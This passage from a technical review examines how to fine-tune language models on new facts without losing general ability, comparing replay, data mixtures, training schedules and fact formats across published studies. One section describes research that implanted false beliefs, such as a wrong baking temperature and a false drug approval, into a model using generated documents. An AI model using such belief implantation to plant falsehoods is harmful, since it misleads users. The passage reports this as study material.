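The weighted penalty then stays about as large as the fact loss. But the weight falls as the penalty grows, so protection weakens as the model drifts further. Forgetting averaged 14.0 points with RAFT and 2.4 with *InstructReplay*, which uses a fixed weight. This rule may not be the cause of the difference, because RAFT also applies its penalty only to answers to fact questions and uses no general prompts.

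When there is room to replay only a few examples, *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) keeps those with the highest surprise, measured as the average loss per token. Its store holds 2% of the training data, divided equally among the earlier tasks. The tests used sequences of up to 15 tasks, mostly text classification, and measured how well the model kept its accuracy on all of them. Combined with a slowly updated second copy of the LoRA weights, the method beat the best earlier methods by up to 5 points on the longer sequences. Two earlier comparisons had found random selection better than selection by surprise, so the advantage may depend on the setting.

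Selecting by surprise seems a poor fit for general answers that the initial model wrote. The purpose of replaying them is to preserve the model's normal behavior, but the most surprising answers are the least typical, including rambling or mistaken ones. Surprise might be more useful for choosing among known facts, where it would pick out those the model has learned least well.

For fine-tuning on a few thousand facts, a team can try several replay weights. Training one of Shi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models with replay took about two GPU-hours, and the saved general answers can be reused in every run. Weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 1 would cover both the range they left untested and the one that worked. Each run should also include a set of two-step questions about the new facts.

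## What the mixture does to multi-step use of the new facts

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of general instruction data on multi-step use of new facts. The nearest one, from 2024, taught a model Chinese law with three amounts of general data, and ordinary mixing made its answers worse. Other studies changed several things at once or tested something other than multi-step use. Together they suggest that general data mainly protects a model's ability to reason with facts in the prompt, and there is little sign that it helps a model connect facts it has to remember.

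### Three ways general data could act

General examples might preserve the habit of reasoning at length, which training on short factual answers seems to weaken.

The general examples might instead change how the model stores the new facts by acting as regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its examples too narrowly. Training on them penalises changes that also affect how the model handles other text. The model may then store the new facts more like those it learned in pretraining, which may make them easier to reason with.

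General examples might also dilute the facts, if they take up training steps or loss weight that the facts would otherwise have had.

A rough formula helps to separate these effects:

$$M \approx r^{k}\, s\, c$$

$M$ is accuracy on multi-step questions, $k$ is the number of new facts each question needs, $r$ is the recall rate, and $s$ is accuracy on the fact-in-context test, where the prompt supplies the facts. $c$ is how often a model that could both recall the facts and pass the fact-in-context test also combines the facts from memory. The formula treats the factors as independent, which is only approximately true.

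| If general data mainly... | Recall | Fact-in-context test | Multi-step use, direct answers | Multi-step use, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preserves the reasoning habit | No change | Rises with a small share, then levels off | Little change | Rises with a small share, then levels off |
| improves storage | Rises, mostly for new wordings | No change | Rises until the general data starts to block learning | Same as for direct answers |
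| dilutes the facts | Falls as the share grows | No change | Falls faster than recall | Falls faster than recall |

Several of these effects could occur together. Suppose a question needs two new facts and $c$ stays at 0.6. With no general data, a model might have $r = 0.95$ and $s = 0.50$, which gives 27%. With a moderate share of general data, it might have $r = 0.90$ and $s = 0.75$, which gives 36%. With a very large share, it might have $r = 0.60$ and $s = 0.78$, which gives 17%. Multi-step accuracy is then highest at the moderate share, although storage has not improved. A team that measures only multi-step accuracy can't tell why it rose or fell. Dilution should matter little when a team adds general examples without removing fact examples, unless there are so many facts that each falls below the threshold frequency.

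Replay did not help Shi and colleagues' models recall reworded facts, and general examples seem unlikely to correct the misplaced storage that Dai and colleagues describe. These earlier points count somewhat against the idea that the mixture improves storage.

The habit account has better support, but only for general data that exercises reasoning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, later training on general instructions eroded a reasoning skill, and mixing in a little of the earlier reasoning data protected it.

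### Adding general data to a fixed set of legal questions

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether a model that learns a new field and keeps its general abilities can use the two together, which they called general capabilities integration. Their training and test questions rely on the same laws, but the test questions also need a skill such as arithmetic. For example, a model might learn in training that interest on a private loan may not exceed four times the market rate, then have to decide in the test whether 10% is legal when the market rate is 3.6%. It is legal, because the limit is 14.4%.

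They trained Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a Chinese assistant model, with LoRA on 19,937 legal questions and answers. The test had 200 calculation questions and 199 reasoning questions, in which the model chose between two options and then gave its reasons or cited the law. Some runs added general instruction examples from a set of 42,010. One used equal numbers of legal and general examples, and another seems to have used the whole general set, about 2.1 general examples for each legal one.

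Liu and colleagues scored the wording of answers with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. In the reasoning test, they gave BLEU credit only when the model chose the right option.

| Training | Legal questions (BLEU) | Reasoning: right option (%) | Reasoning: complete answer (%) | Calculation (BLEU) | Average BLEU, reasoning and calculation |
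|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 7.8 | 88.4 | 100 | 6.9 | 7.62 |
| Legal data only | 29.8 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 19.7 | 18.05 |
| Legal and general data, 1:1 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 69.9 | 16.6 | 13.95 |
| Legal data and the whole general set | 28.7 | 66.8 | 99.0 | 19.3 | 16.28 |
| Legal and general data, with a gate and a penalty for drift | 27.1 | 88.4 | 97.0 | 18.8 | 19.86 |
| ALoRA, legal data only | 31.0 | 87.4 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 19.50 |
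| ALoRA, legal and general data | 30.8 | 89.9 | 99.0 | 20.1 | 20.73 |

With ordinary LoRA, the average fell from 18.05 to 13.95 when the model also trained on an equal amount of general data, and recovered to 16.28 with the larger amount. Scores on the legal questions hardly changed, so dilution doesn't explain the fall. The habit account doesn't fit well either, because under it even the smaller amount of general data should have helped.

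Some of the pattern may be noise. The drop from 68% to 56% in right options is about 2.6 standard errors, so the small number of questions probably doesn't explain it. But the figures appear to come from single training runs, and the rate of complete answers goes from 85% to 70% to 99%, which suggests that runs differ a lot.

Scores also fell in two other groups of legal tests. The first tested responses to malicious questions and to questions that misquote the law. Its average score fell from 44.39 with legal data alone to 40.87 with a 1:1 mixture and 36.29 with all the data, which here meant about 0.6 general examples for each legal one. The second tested the model's ability to summarise legal events and answer questions about them. Its average fell from 37.05 with legal data alone to 32.49 at 1:1 and 32.70 at 7:1. Ordinary mixing lowered the score in all six comparisons, but a larger share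 of general data did not consistently lower it further.

One explanation is that the kind of general data caused the harm, not the amount. The initial model chose the right option 88% of the time, training on legal data cut this to 68%, and ordinary general examples never restored it. A method that also penalised changes in the model's predictions on the general examples kept accuracy at 88%. This method included a learned gate on the LoRA output, so the penalty may not explain the whole result, but the result agrees with the finding by Shi and colleagues that general data protects a model best when it keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was before.

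Liu and colleagues' main point was that keeping general abilities isn't enough for a model to reason with new facts. One method they tried, DAS, limits how much training changes the parts of the network that matter most for general tasks. The resulting model scored 26.8 on the legal questions, so it had learned much of the material, and it still chose the right option as often as the initial model. Yet it averaged 7.09 on the reasoning and calculation tests, slightly below the initial model's 7.62. On calculation questions, many of the trained models recited the relevant law without applying it. Some quoted the right article on dividing property in a divorce and then divided the property wrongly.

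Their remedy, ALoRA, changes the part of the network that learns. In LoRA, the correction to a token's hidden state depends only on that state. ALoRA also lets the correction draw on earlier tokens. Leaving out dropout (random omissions during training), the correction for token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = B\,A\Big(h_t + \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\,v_j\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the token's hidden state and $A$ and $B$ are the two small trained matrices. The vector $v_j$ carries information about token $j$ from the previous layer, and the learned weight $a_{tj}$ sets how much token $t$ uses it. The adapter can then respond differently to a question that asks for a calculation and one that asks for the text of a law.

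With ALoRA, adding general data raised the average score on reasoning and calculation from 19.50 to 20.73. When Liu and colleagues removed the attention to earlier tokens, the mixed-data score fell to 15.54, and doubling the rank to make up for the lost weights raised it only to 17.72. In the other two groups of tests, ALoRA scored slightly lower with general data than without it (45.43 against 47.20, and 35.99 against 37.33).

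Two weaknesses limit what the study can show about new facts. Liu and colleagues did not check which laws the initial model already knew, and it may have seen some in training because Chinese law is public. BLEU scores also depend more on wording than on correct reasoning. One of their sample answers is about a loan at 18% when the market rate is 4.3% and the legal limit is four times that, or 17.2%. In the English translation, the model correctly concludes that the rate is too high but wrongly says it exceeds the limit "by more than four times".

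### Better reasoning or better memory?

The most encouraging result for mixing comes from *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to turn documents into training examples for a second model. The first model listed the people, places and things in each document, extracted the facts about each, and worded every fact so that it named its subject. It then removed duplicates and paraphrased the remaining facts. Simple templates turned each sentence into the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about Odile Brandt."

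Ovadia and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions. Companies has 690 questions about 23 invented firms and mostly measures recall. The second set covers obscure subjects from Wikipedia. MultiHop-RAG has questions that require combining information from several news articles. The model answered these both from memory and with the relevant articles in the prompt, and the version with articles is a fact-in-context test. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the percentage correct for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

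| Training | Companies | MultiHop-RAG, from memory | MultiHop-RAG, with articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 0.0 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| Continued pretraining on the documents | 4.2 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| Continued pretraining on rephrased documents | 17.7 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| Synthetic continued pretraining | 53.5 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8 | 56.5 | 80.0 |

Synthetic continued pretraining trains on generated text about pairs or triplets of entities from the documents. All three pretraining methods had a second stage of instruction tuning, whereas Knowledge-Instruct trained on facts and general instructions together. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the general examples acted as regularisation and so protected the model's ability to reason over its knowledge.

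The table is stronger evidence of better reasoning than of better memory. Knowledge-Instruct leads synthetic continued pretraining by about 6 points from memory and 11 points with the articles supplied. Knowledge-Instruct's score from memory is 71% of its score with the articles, compared with 73% for synthetic continued pretraining. In the formula, $s$ is higher for Knowledge-Instruct and the product of the other factors is about the same. Its better score from memory may therefore only reflect that the model handles this type of question better.

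Results on a second model, Phi-4-14B, suggest the opposite. Knowledge-Instruct scored 60.9 from memory, compared with 36.7 for the better of two pretraining methods. With the articles in the prompt, the scores were much closer, at 79.6 and 75.6. Knowledge-Instruct clearly helped Phi-4 remember more, though Ovadia and colleagues did not run synthetic continued pretraining on this model.

Neither comparison can isolate the effect of mixing, because the methods also differ in the form of the facts and the number of training stages. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the form of the facts alone can matter a great deal. Accuracy on the Companies questions rose as Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases of each fact, and levelled off at about three paraphrases.

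Synthetic continued pretraining already mixes general text into its first stage, so this is also not a comparison of training with and without general data. Continued pretraining on documents damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and Ovadia and colleagues tried to repair this with 10,000 general instruction examples. Synthetic continued pretraining's lower score with articles in the prompt may come from similar damage that its second stage did not fully repair.

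Ovadia and colleagues do not report how much general data they mixed into Knowledge-Instruct, so a team can't copy the ratio. Their formal definition of the training set includes only the fact examples, and they mention the general data when discussing why the method works. They also do not report a run with the same fact examples and no general data, which would have tested the regularisation explanation directly.

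General examples alone might also account for part of Knowledge-Instruct's 9-point gain over the initial model on MultiHop-RAG with the articles supplied. When Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only on general instructions, its average on nine public benchmarks rose from 61.0 to 63.6, close to the 63.9 for Knowledge-Instruct. But they do not report how that model did on MultiHop-RAG with the articles supplied.

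In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions about analog circuits, on general reasoning examples, or on both. They made 15,310 circuit questions from 20 textbooks, with a written chain of reasoning for each answer, and used 20,000 general examples in mathematics, code and science. Training included a KL penalty for drifting from the model's initial predictions. They tested each version on 1,181 multiple-choice questions about analog circuits.

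| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 68.92 |
| General examples only | 79.93 |
| Circuit examples only | 82.81 |
| Both | 84.59 |

General examples alone raised accuracy by 11 points, although Chen and colleagues had not included them to teach anything about circuits. Much of the test must therefore measure the ability to reason with knowledge the model already had. The circuit examples also contain long chains of reasoning, so part of their 14-point gain may come from improving that same ability. Training on both added 16 points, compared with the 25 or so expected if the two gains were separate.

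The mixture scored 1.78 points higher than circuit data alone, but this advantage may not be real. Three runs of the mixed training with different random seeds scored between 82.98% and 84.59%, and the table reports the highest. Their average, 83.91%, is only 1.1 points above the circuit-only score, which seems to come from a single run. With this many questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1 point.

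Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL penalty while training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy was 55.6% without the penalty, 79.9% at a weight of 0.1 and 76.6% at 0.5. The storage account predicts this rise and fall, but it would also occur if the penalty simply protected the model from damage. The benchmark does not separate recall from multi-step use, so it cannot show whether the penalty made the facts easier to combine.

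### Using a fact only when it is relevant

A model can also use a new fact too often. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false facts, for example that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, they trained a separate copy of the model on 40,000 generated documents that present the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

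They then tested whether the models used the fact in tasks that didn't ask about it. For the cake example, the model had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget task is several steps away from the fact, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The trained models generally used the false fact in these tasks, except when that fact was absurd, such as a new law of gravity.

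This is much better than the multi-step results of Dai and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues, but the conditions were far easier. Each model learned only one fact, and Dai and colleagues found that the knowing-using gap tends to widen as the number of facts grows. Training on that fact used about 20 million tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many as Zhao and colleagues used per fact (about 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,500 tokens). The documents were also based on a detailed description that included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read some of the conclusions in training.

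Slocum and colleagues varied the amount of general text. When trained without web pages, their models mentioned the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. One model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in as many web pages as generated documents reduced these mentions. Starting each generated document with a fixed marker, excluded from the loss, reduced them further, because the model learned to produce text like these documents mainly after the marker.

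These changes did not strongly affect how deeply the models believed the fact. The tests included questions about the fact's implications, so this is some evidence that general text neither helps nor harms reasoning with a new fact. However, the comparison covered only two amounts of general text, none and a 1:1 mix. Another experiment, on a much smaller model, added increasing amounts of general text to 8,000 fact documents. Belief in the fact held up, but the tests were direct questions, multiple-choice questions and comparisons of two accounts, not tasks further removed from the fact.

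The general data in these experiments was mostly web text. One variant, trained on a 1:1 mix of generated conversations about the fact and general assistant conversations, also worked well. Slocum and colleagues do not report trying other ratios for that variant.

Their results suggest that general data also teaches a model when a new fact is irrelevant. A model that mentions Odile Brandt in every answer about business would do well on some multi-step questions about her without reasoning. A team should therefore include test questions to which the new facts are irrelevant, and check that the model leaves them out.

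### Practice at combining remembered facts

Ordinary general examples rarely require a model to recall one fact after another. The train problem, for instance, gives every number in the question. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture in which the other data does give practice in recalling facts in sequence.

The experiment used a small artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation links every entity to another, which gives 512 facts. A one-layer transformer was trained from scratch on two kinds of example. Atomic examples each state one fact, and together they cover all 512. Reasoning examples follow a chain of relations step by step, but they leave out some of the facts. The test uses chains that include those missing facts. This is like teaching a model that Odile Brandt was born in Turku, showing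 it worked two-step answers only about other people, and then asking it a two-step question that depends on her birthplace.

The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{atomic}} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{step }\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on atomic examples, $L$ is the length of a chain, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step }\ell}$ is the loss on step $\ell$ of a chain. At $\beta = 1$ the model never practises combining facts, and at $\beta = 0$ it never sees the facts that the test depends on.

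A mixture of atomic examples and chains did better than either alone. The best share of atomic examples generally rose as chains became longer, which Huang and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that longer chains take up more of a fixed training budget, so the model needs more atomic examples to learn the facts that the chains leave out. The best share also tended to be higher when the chains covered more of the facts. Several shares often gave nearly the same accuracy, so the exact choice often mattered little.

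These results come from a tiny network learning an artificial world, and the examples that helped were not general instructions. They still lend some support to including two-step questions about people and places the model already knows. But practice with known facts may carry over less well to new ones in a large pretrained model, where the two sets can differ much more than two halves of the same artificial world. Zhao and colleagues' models struggled even after practice with the new facts themselves.

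## Training on both at once or one after the other

Most of the mixtures described so far put the new facts and the general examples into one training set. A team can also train on one after the other, but then the order matters, because a model tends to forget what the latest stage of training leaves out.

| Schedule | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Facts, then general instructions | The model forgets Odile Brandt while it practises arithmetic and letter-writing. |
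| General instructions, then facts | The model finishes on short factual answers and loses the habit of working things out. |
| Both together | The two kinds of data interfere, and the model gets no preparation before it meets the facts. |
| Two stages, with a small share of the first data kept in the second | The share may be too small to protect the rest, and the team has one more setting to tune. |

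A team that fine-tunes a released assistant on facts alone is using the general-then-facts schedule, since the developer has already done the instruction tuning. Shi and colleagues' models lost 35 points on written tasks under this schedule. *InstructReplay* trains on facts and instruction data together, but starts from a model that already has general abilities. Most of the studies below started from base models, which had not yet acquired those abilities.

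### A two-stage schedule for skills

Early work on training schedules studied skills. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaMA base models on worked mathematics solutions, programming tasks and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They tested mathematics on GSM8K (school word problems), code on HumanEval, and general ability on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10.

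Mathematics scores rose steadily with more data, while general ability appeared after about 1,000 conversations and then improved slowly. Mixing the three kinds of data gave better results than training on each separately when the sets were small (1/256 of the full data), but worse results when they were complete. To test whether the amount or the ratio caused the conflict, Dong and colleagues fixed the amount of one kind of data and varied the other. The ratio hardly affected mathematics or conversation scores, but code scores fluctuated, which they attribute to the code inside ShareGPT. Removing the code and mathematics conversations from ShareGPT reduced the conflict.

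They then compared schedules, always putting the conversations last when they trained in stages.

| Schedule | 7B: maths (%) | 7B: code (%) | 7B: conversation | 33B: maths (%) | 33B: code (%) | 33B: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then conversations | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths together, then conversations | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
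| The same, with 1/256 of the code and maths kept in the last stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

Keeping 1/256 of the specialised data in the last stage recovered 9 points in mathematics on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, without reducing conversational ability. The code results are less certain, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and the 7B model solved just four more. Dong and colleagues, who call the method dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, list shares of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, although their main results use 1/256. Raising the share from zero to 1/256 improved both specialised and general ability. Between 1/256 and 1/4, gains in one came with losses in the other, and above 1/4 general ability declined.

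This may not carry over to new facts. Mathematics solutions exercise much the same skill, so a small sample can stand in for the whole set, but an example giving Odile Brandt's birthplace contains nothing about Mikko Aho's. The share that worked for mathematics is therefore no guide to the share needed for facts, and a small sample of facts might not protect the others at all.

### Keeping facts through later training

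In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 2,000 facts until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on other data and tested it on the facts again. One set of facts paired random eight-character strings, and the other two were questions from PopQA and TriviaQA that the model could not answer beforehand.

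When the second stage was chat, code or mathematics, the model kept on average 39% of the string pairs and 58% of each of the two question sets. When the second stage was another set of facts, it kept 14% of the string pairs and 47% and 40% of the question sets. Retention varied widely with the second dataset. The model remembered 9% of the TriviaQA facts after training on GSM8K and 88% after training on the harder MATH problems.

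Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. Replay adds some of the original facts to the second stage. REMIX, their own method, uses none of those facts and instead adds two parts of unrelated text, either random English words or ordinary pretraining text, for each part of training data. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still recalled after a second stage of chat, code or mathematics. The two "nothing" rows come from separate sets of runs.

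| Added to training | String pairs | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (comparison for replay) | 40.1 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| 1% of the facts, in the second stage | 73.9 | 92.7 | 81.8 |
| 10% of the facts, in the second stage | 83.9 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Nothing (comparison for unrelated text) | 38.9 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| Random words, alongside the facts | 77.9 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| Pretraining text, alongside the facts | 52.2 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
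| Pretraining text, in the second stage | 29.8 | 72.2 | 56.3 |
| Random words alongside the facts, then pretraining text | 60.8 | 73.8 | 62.0 |

Replay also protects facts that aren't replayed. With 10% replay, the model saw 200 of the 2,000 string pairs again and recalled 83.9% of the full set. Even if it recalled all 200, it must also have recalled about 82% of the other 1,800. This fits Zheng and colleagues' evidence that much forgetting is a failure to retrieve, which a few examples can repair. So keeping a small share of the first-stage data, as Dong and colleagues did, does seem to work for facts, provided that the second stage trains on general tasks.

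If the second stage teaches more facts, 10% replay works much less well. When the second stage taught three other fact sets, replay raised recall of the string pairs from 18% to only 42%, while mixing random words into the first stage and pretraining text into the second raised it to 67%. A team that adds a new batch of facts every month should therefore consider mixing in general text, while one that follows its facts with instruction tuning will do better by replaying some of the facts.

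To explain forgetting, Chen and colleagues approximate each stage by a single update. If $\theta_A$ is the model's weights after learning the facts $A$, $\theta_B$ its weights after an update on other data $B$, and $\eta$ the learning rate, the loss on the facts changes by about

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_B)-\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta_A)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A)$$

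Second-stage training raises the loss on the facts when the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. Mixing in other text can help by moving the weights to a place where the gradients conflict less, or by changing the direction of the second-stage update. But a model that has memorised the facts has a gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_A$ close to zero, so the first-order change in its loss on them nearly vanishes whatever the second-stage data $B$ contains. That leaves the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_B^{\top}H_A\nabla\mathcal{L}_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_A$ is the curvature of the loss on the facts. This term cannot be negative near a minimum, so almost any further training does some damage. Replaying the facts limits this damage in the same way that general examples protect general ability.

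Chen and colleagues deliberately trained the model until it fitted both datasets almost perfectly. This left it scoring 17.5–19% on MMLU without mixing and 21.5–27% with REMIX, compared with 25% for random guessing. Gentler training would probably cause less forgetting, which might also make replay less beneficial.

### Practising questions before learning the facts

An earlier training stage can also affect how well the model learns in the next one. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about 256 Wikipedia articles on films of 2023. They also had 1,720 other film articles, with questions and answers, to use in training. The base model answered 9.5% of the test questions correctly without the article and 72.2% with it in the prompt. The table shows the model's accuracy after training in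 different orders.

| Order of training | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| New articles only | 27.6 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 |
| All articles, then practice questions mixed with the new articles | 30.2 |
| Everything mixed in one stage | 39.4 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then new articles | 32.5 |
| Practice questions with their articles, then new articles | 45.4 |
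| Practice questions, then the same questions with their articles, then new articles | 48.1 |

Models are usually trained on documents first and on questions afterwards. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the question stage might make the model forget the new articles, so they mixed those articles into it. Accuracy barely changed (30.2% against 30.3%), which suggests that forgetting was not the problem. By the question stage, the model had already trained on the new articles without first learning how people ask about such material. Mixing documents and questions from the start improved accuracy, but less than training on questions first.

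The practice questions worked best when the model trained on them together with their own articles. Training on the questions alone gave a score of only 28.6%. When the practice articles followed in a separate stage, accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30%. Practice also helped across subjects. A model that practised on other topics scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for a model trained on the same material in the usual order.

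Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated the effect of earlier practice in October 2026. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small base model, in two stages:

1. One copy learned 1,000 capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other saw the same facts as statements, questions, dialogues, commands and lines such as "Capital of A: B".
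2. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

Both copies could complete the trained statement for more than 99% of the new facts tested. Given a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither had trained on, the copy that had seen only statements was never right, while the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time. The statement-only copy still scored zero after four times as many updates on the new facts. The problem was retrieval, because replacing its hidden state just before the answer with the one from the statement form raised its accuracy to 96.3%.

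The practice can help even when its facts are false. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the list form was still 63.9%. After practice on currencies, it was 90%. A small amount of practice also helped. With 5% exposure to the other question forms, accuracy on the list form was 38%, compared with 0.3% for the same exposure to reworded statements.

However, the practice carried over mainly to similar wording. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to only 16.5% on "X's capital is" and from zero to 22.7% on "X capital:". Neither form shares a pair of adjacent tokens with the practised ones. Answering the Turku question directly is even harder, because the model must look up a birthplace for a name the question doesn't mention. If the model writes out its steps, it can choose the wording of the lookup, perhaps repeating the statement it trained on. Practice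 with question forms may therefore matter most for recall and for short direct answers.

Released assistants have already had much of this practice. Even without it in the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60% on the list form, which Jang and colleagues attribute to its pretraining. Training on general instructions before facts should therefore help a base model more than an instruction-tuned one.

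### General instructions inside domain pretraining

Both of those studies used factual questions as practice. *Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2025), from a separate group, used general instructions. It removed the chat markers from about 326,000 instruction examples and mixed them, along with answers from a preference dataset, into documents on one domain as plain text. The general text came to about 0.09 billion tokens, compared with 0.7 billion for mathematics, 1 billion for code and 4 billion for Wikipedia, so it made up between 2% and 11% of the mixture, depending on the domain. A short second stage reused 10,000 of the instruction examples and 10,000 preference pairs to teach the model the chat format.

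The first stage also used a penalty for drifting from the initial model. Suppose the new fact is that Odile Brandt was born in Turku, but after "Odile Brandt was born in" the initial model expects "Helsinki" and ranks "Turku" far lower. The method swaps the scores of those two tokens, leaves the others unchanged, and pulls the model towards the result. The penalty therefore doesn't oppose the new fact, whereas an ordinary KL penalty on the same sentence would. The ordinary loss has a weight of 0.8 and the penalty 0.2.

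Jiang and colleagues adapted two base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, to each of the three domains and averaged their scores over five groups of benchmarks. Continued pretraining on documents alone lowered the average by 3.2 points across the six runs. Adding the general text removed almost all of that loss, and adding the penalty as well raised the average to 0.9 points above that of the base models.

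The evidence that general text helped the models learn the documents is weaker. The Wikipedia tests were two standard trivia sets, which weren't limited to facts the models lacked. After the chat stage, the adapted Llama scored 33.2 on them, against 28.3 for the usual sequence of stages and 33.7 for a chat model never trained on the Wikipedia documents. The adapted Qwen2 beat both alternatives, scoring 34.6 against 30.3 and 28.1.

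### Choosing a schedule for multi-step use

None of these experiments tested whether a model could combine two facts it had just learned. Dong and colleagues tested multi-step mathematics, but the problems supply the facts needed to solve them. The pre-instruction-tuning and request-form experiments tested only recall, and *Mix-CPT* used general benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues came a little closer with their string pairs. They gave the model two keys and asked for the value of the first, or asked for a value with one character changed. After a second stage of training on general tasks, accuracy on the first task was 8.6% without mixing and 29.1% with random words mixed into the fact stage. On the second task, no method got above 3.4%. REMIX also made the correct answer readable one or two layers earlier. This should help according to Dai and colleagues' account, but the shift was small and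 the facts were still hard to use.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) also come close to testing this comparison in *SELF-TUNING*. They trained Llama 2 7B on practice documents with questions and comprehension exercises, then on new documents mixed with the practice questions, and finally on the new documents alone. Keeping the practice questions in the middle stage raised exact recall of the new facts from 23.7% to 31.5%. Training on the questions again just before the new documents gave only 25.9%, so mixing the earlier data into the later stage worked better than repeating it first.

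They also asked the models to judge from memory whether statements about the new documents were true. The model without the review scored 50.4%, against 44.3% for the model with it. The usual order scored 39.1% and pre-instruction-tuning 11.9%, although pre-instruction-tuning had done better on recall. These figures are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 65.8%. But they show that a schedule chosen for recall can do badly on another kind of question.

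The choice therefore rests on inference. Training on facts and then on general instructions ends with longer answers, which should help the model write out its steps. But a model that forgets either fact can't use both on a question that needs two new ones. If losses are independent, a model that retains 65% of its facts has both for only 42% of such questions, while one that retains 96%, as with 10% replay on PopQA, has both for 92%. A team that uses this order should include some of the facts in the second stage.

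Finishing on facts alone is the worst choice for written reasoning. Training on facts and general instruction data together avoids this and is the simplest schedule to run. Ovadia and colleagues trained Knowledge-Instruct this way, though they didn't compare it with other orders of the same data.

For a released assistant, training on general instruction data and new facts together is the sensible default. For a base model, or an assistant that recalls facts only in their trained wording, a short first stage of varied questions about other facts is worth adding, and it could include worked two-step questions. The next stage should combine the new facts with some of these questions and the general examples, so that training does not end on facts alone.

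## Changing the fact examples or the training objective

Suppose a team has mixed in general examples, and the model does as well on general benchmarks as it did before fine-tuning. It answers the Turku question correctly when the prompt states both facts, but gets it wrong from memory. More general data is unlikely to help, because the model hasn't lost general ability. The team should instead change how the model learns the facts, by rewriting the fact examples, training on different answers, or changing the training objective.

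### Fact examples that the model can't answer by copying

The simplest change is to the form of the fact examples. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) wrote the same 126 facts about 2024 events in four forms. The model had to answer a question about the fact, fill in a blank where the key information had been removed, translate a French version back into English, or convert a sentence into JSON, a structured data format. They trained five models on each form separately, without general data.

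The models were tested on reworded direct questions and on questions, written by people recruited online, that apply a fact in a wider setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

| Form of the training examples | Direct questions | Questions that apply the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 53 | 24 |
| Fill in the blank | 34 | 15 |
| Sentence to JSON | 20 | 16 |
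| French to English | 16 | 12 |

The paper's summary gives 48% for questions and answers, 17% for translation and 20% for JSON. The five models the paper lists average 53% rather than 48% for questions and answers, but the gap between the forms is large either way. Most models scored 5–10% on the direct questions before training.

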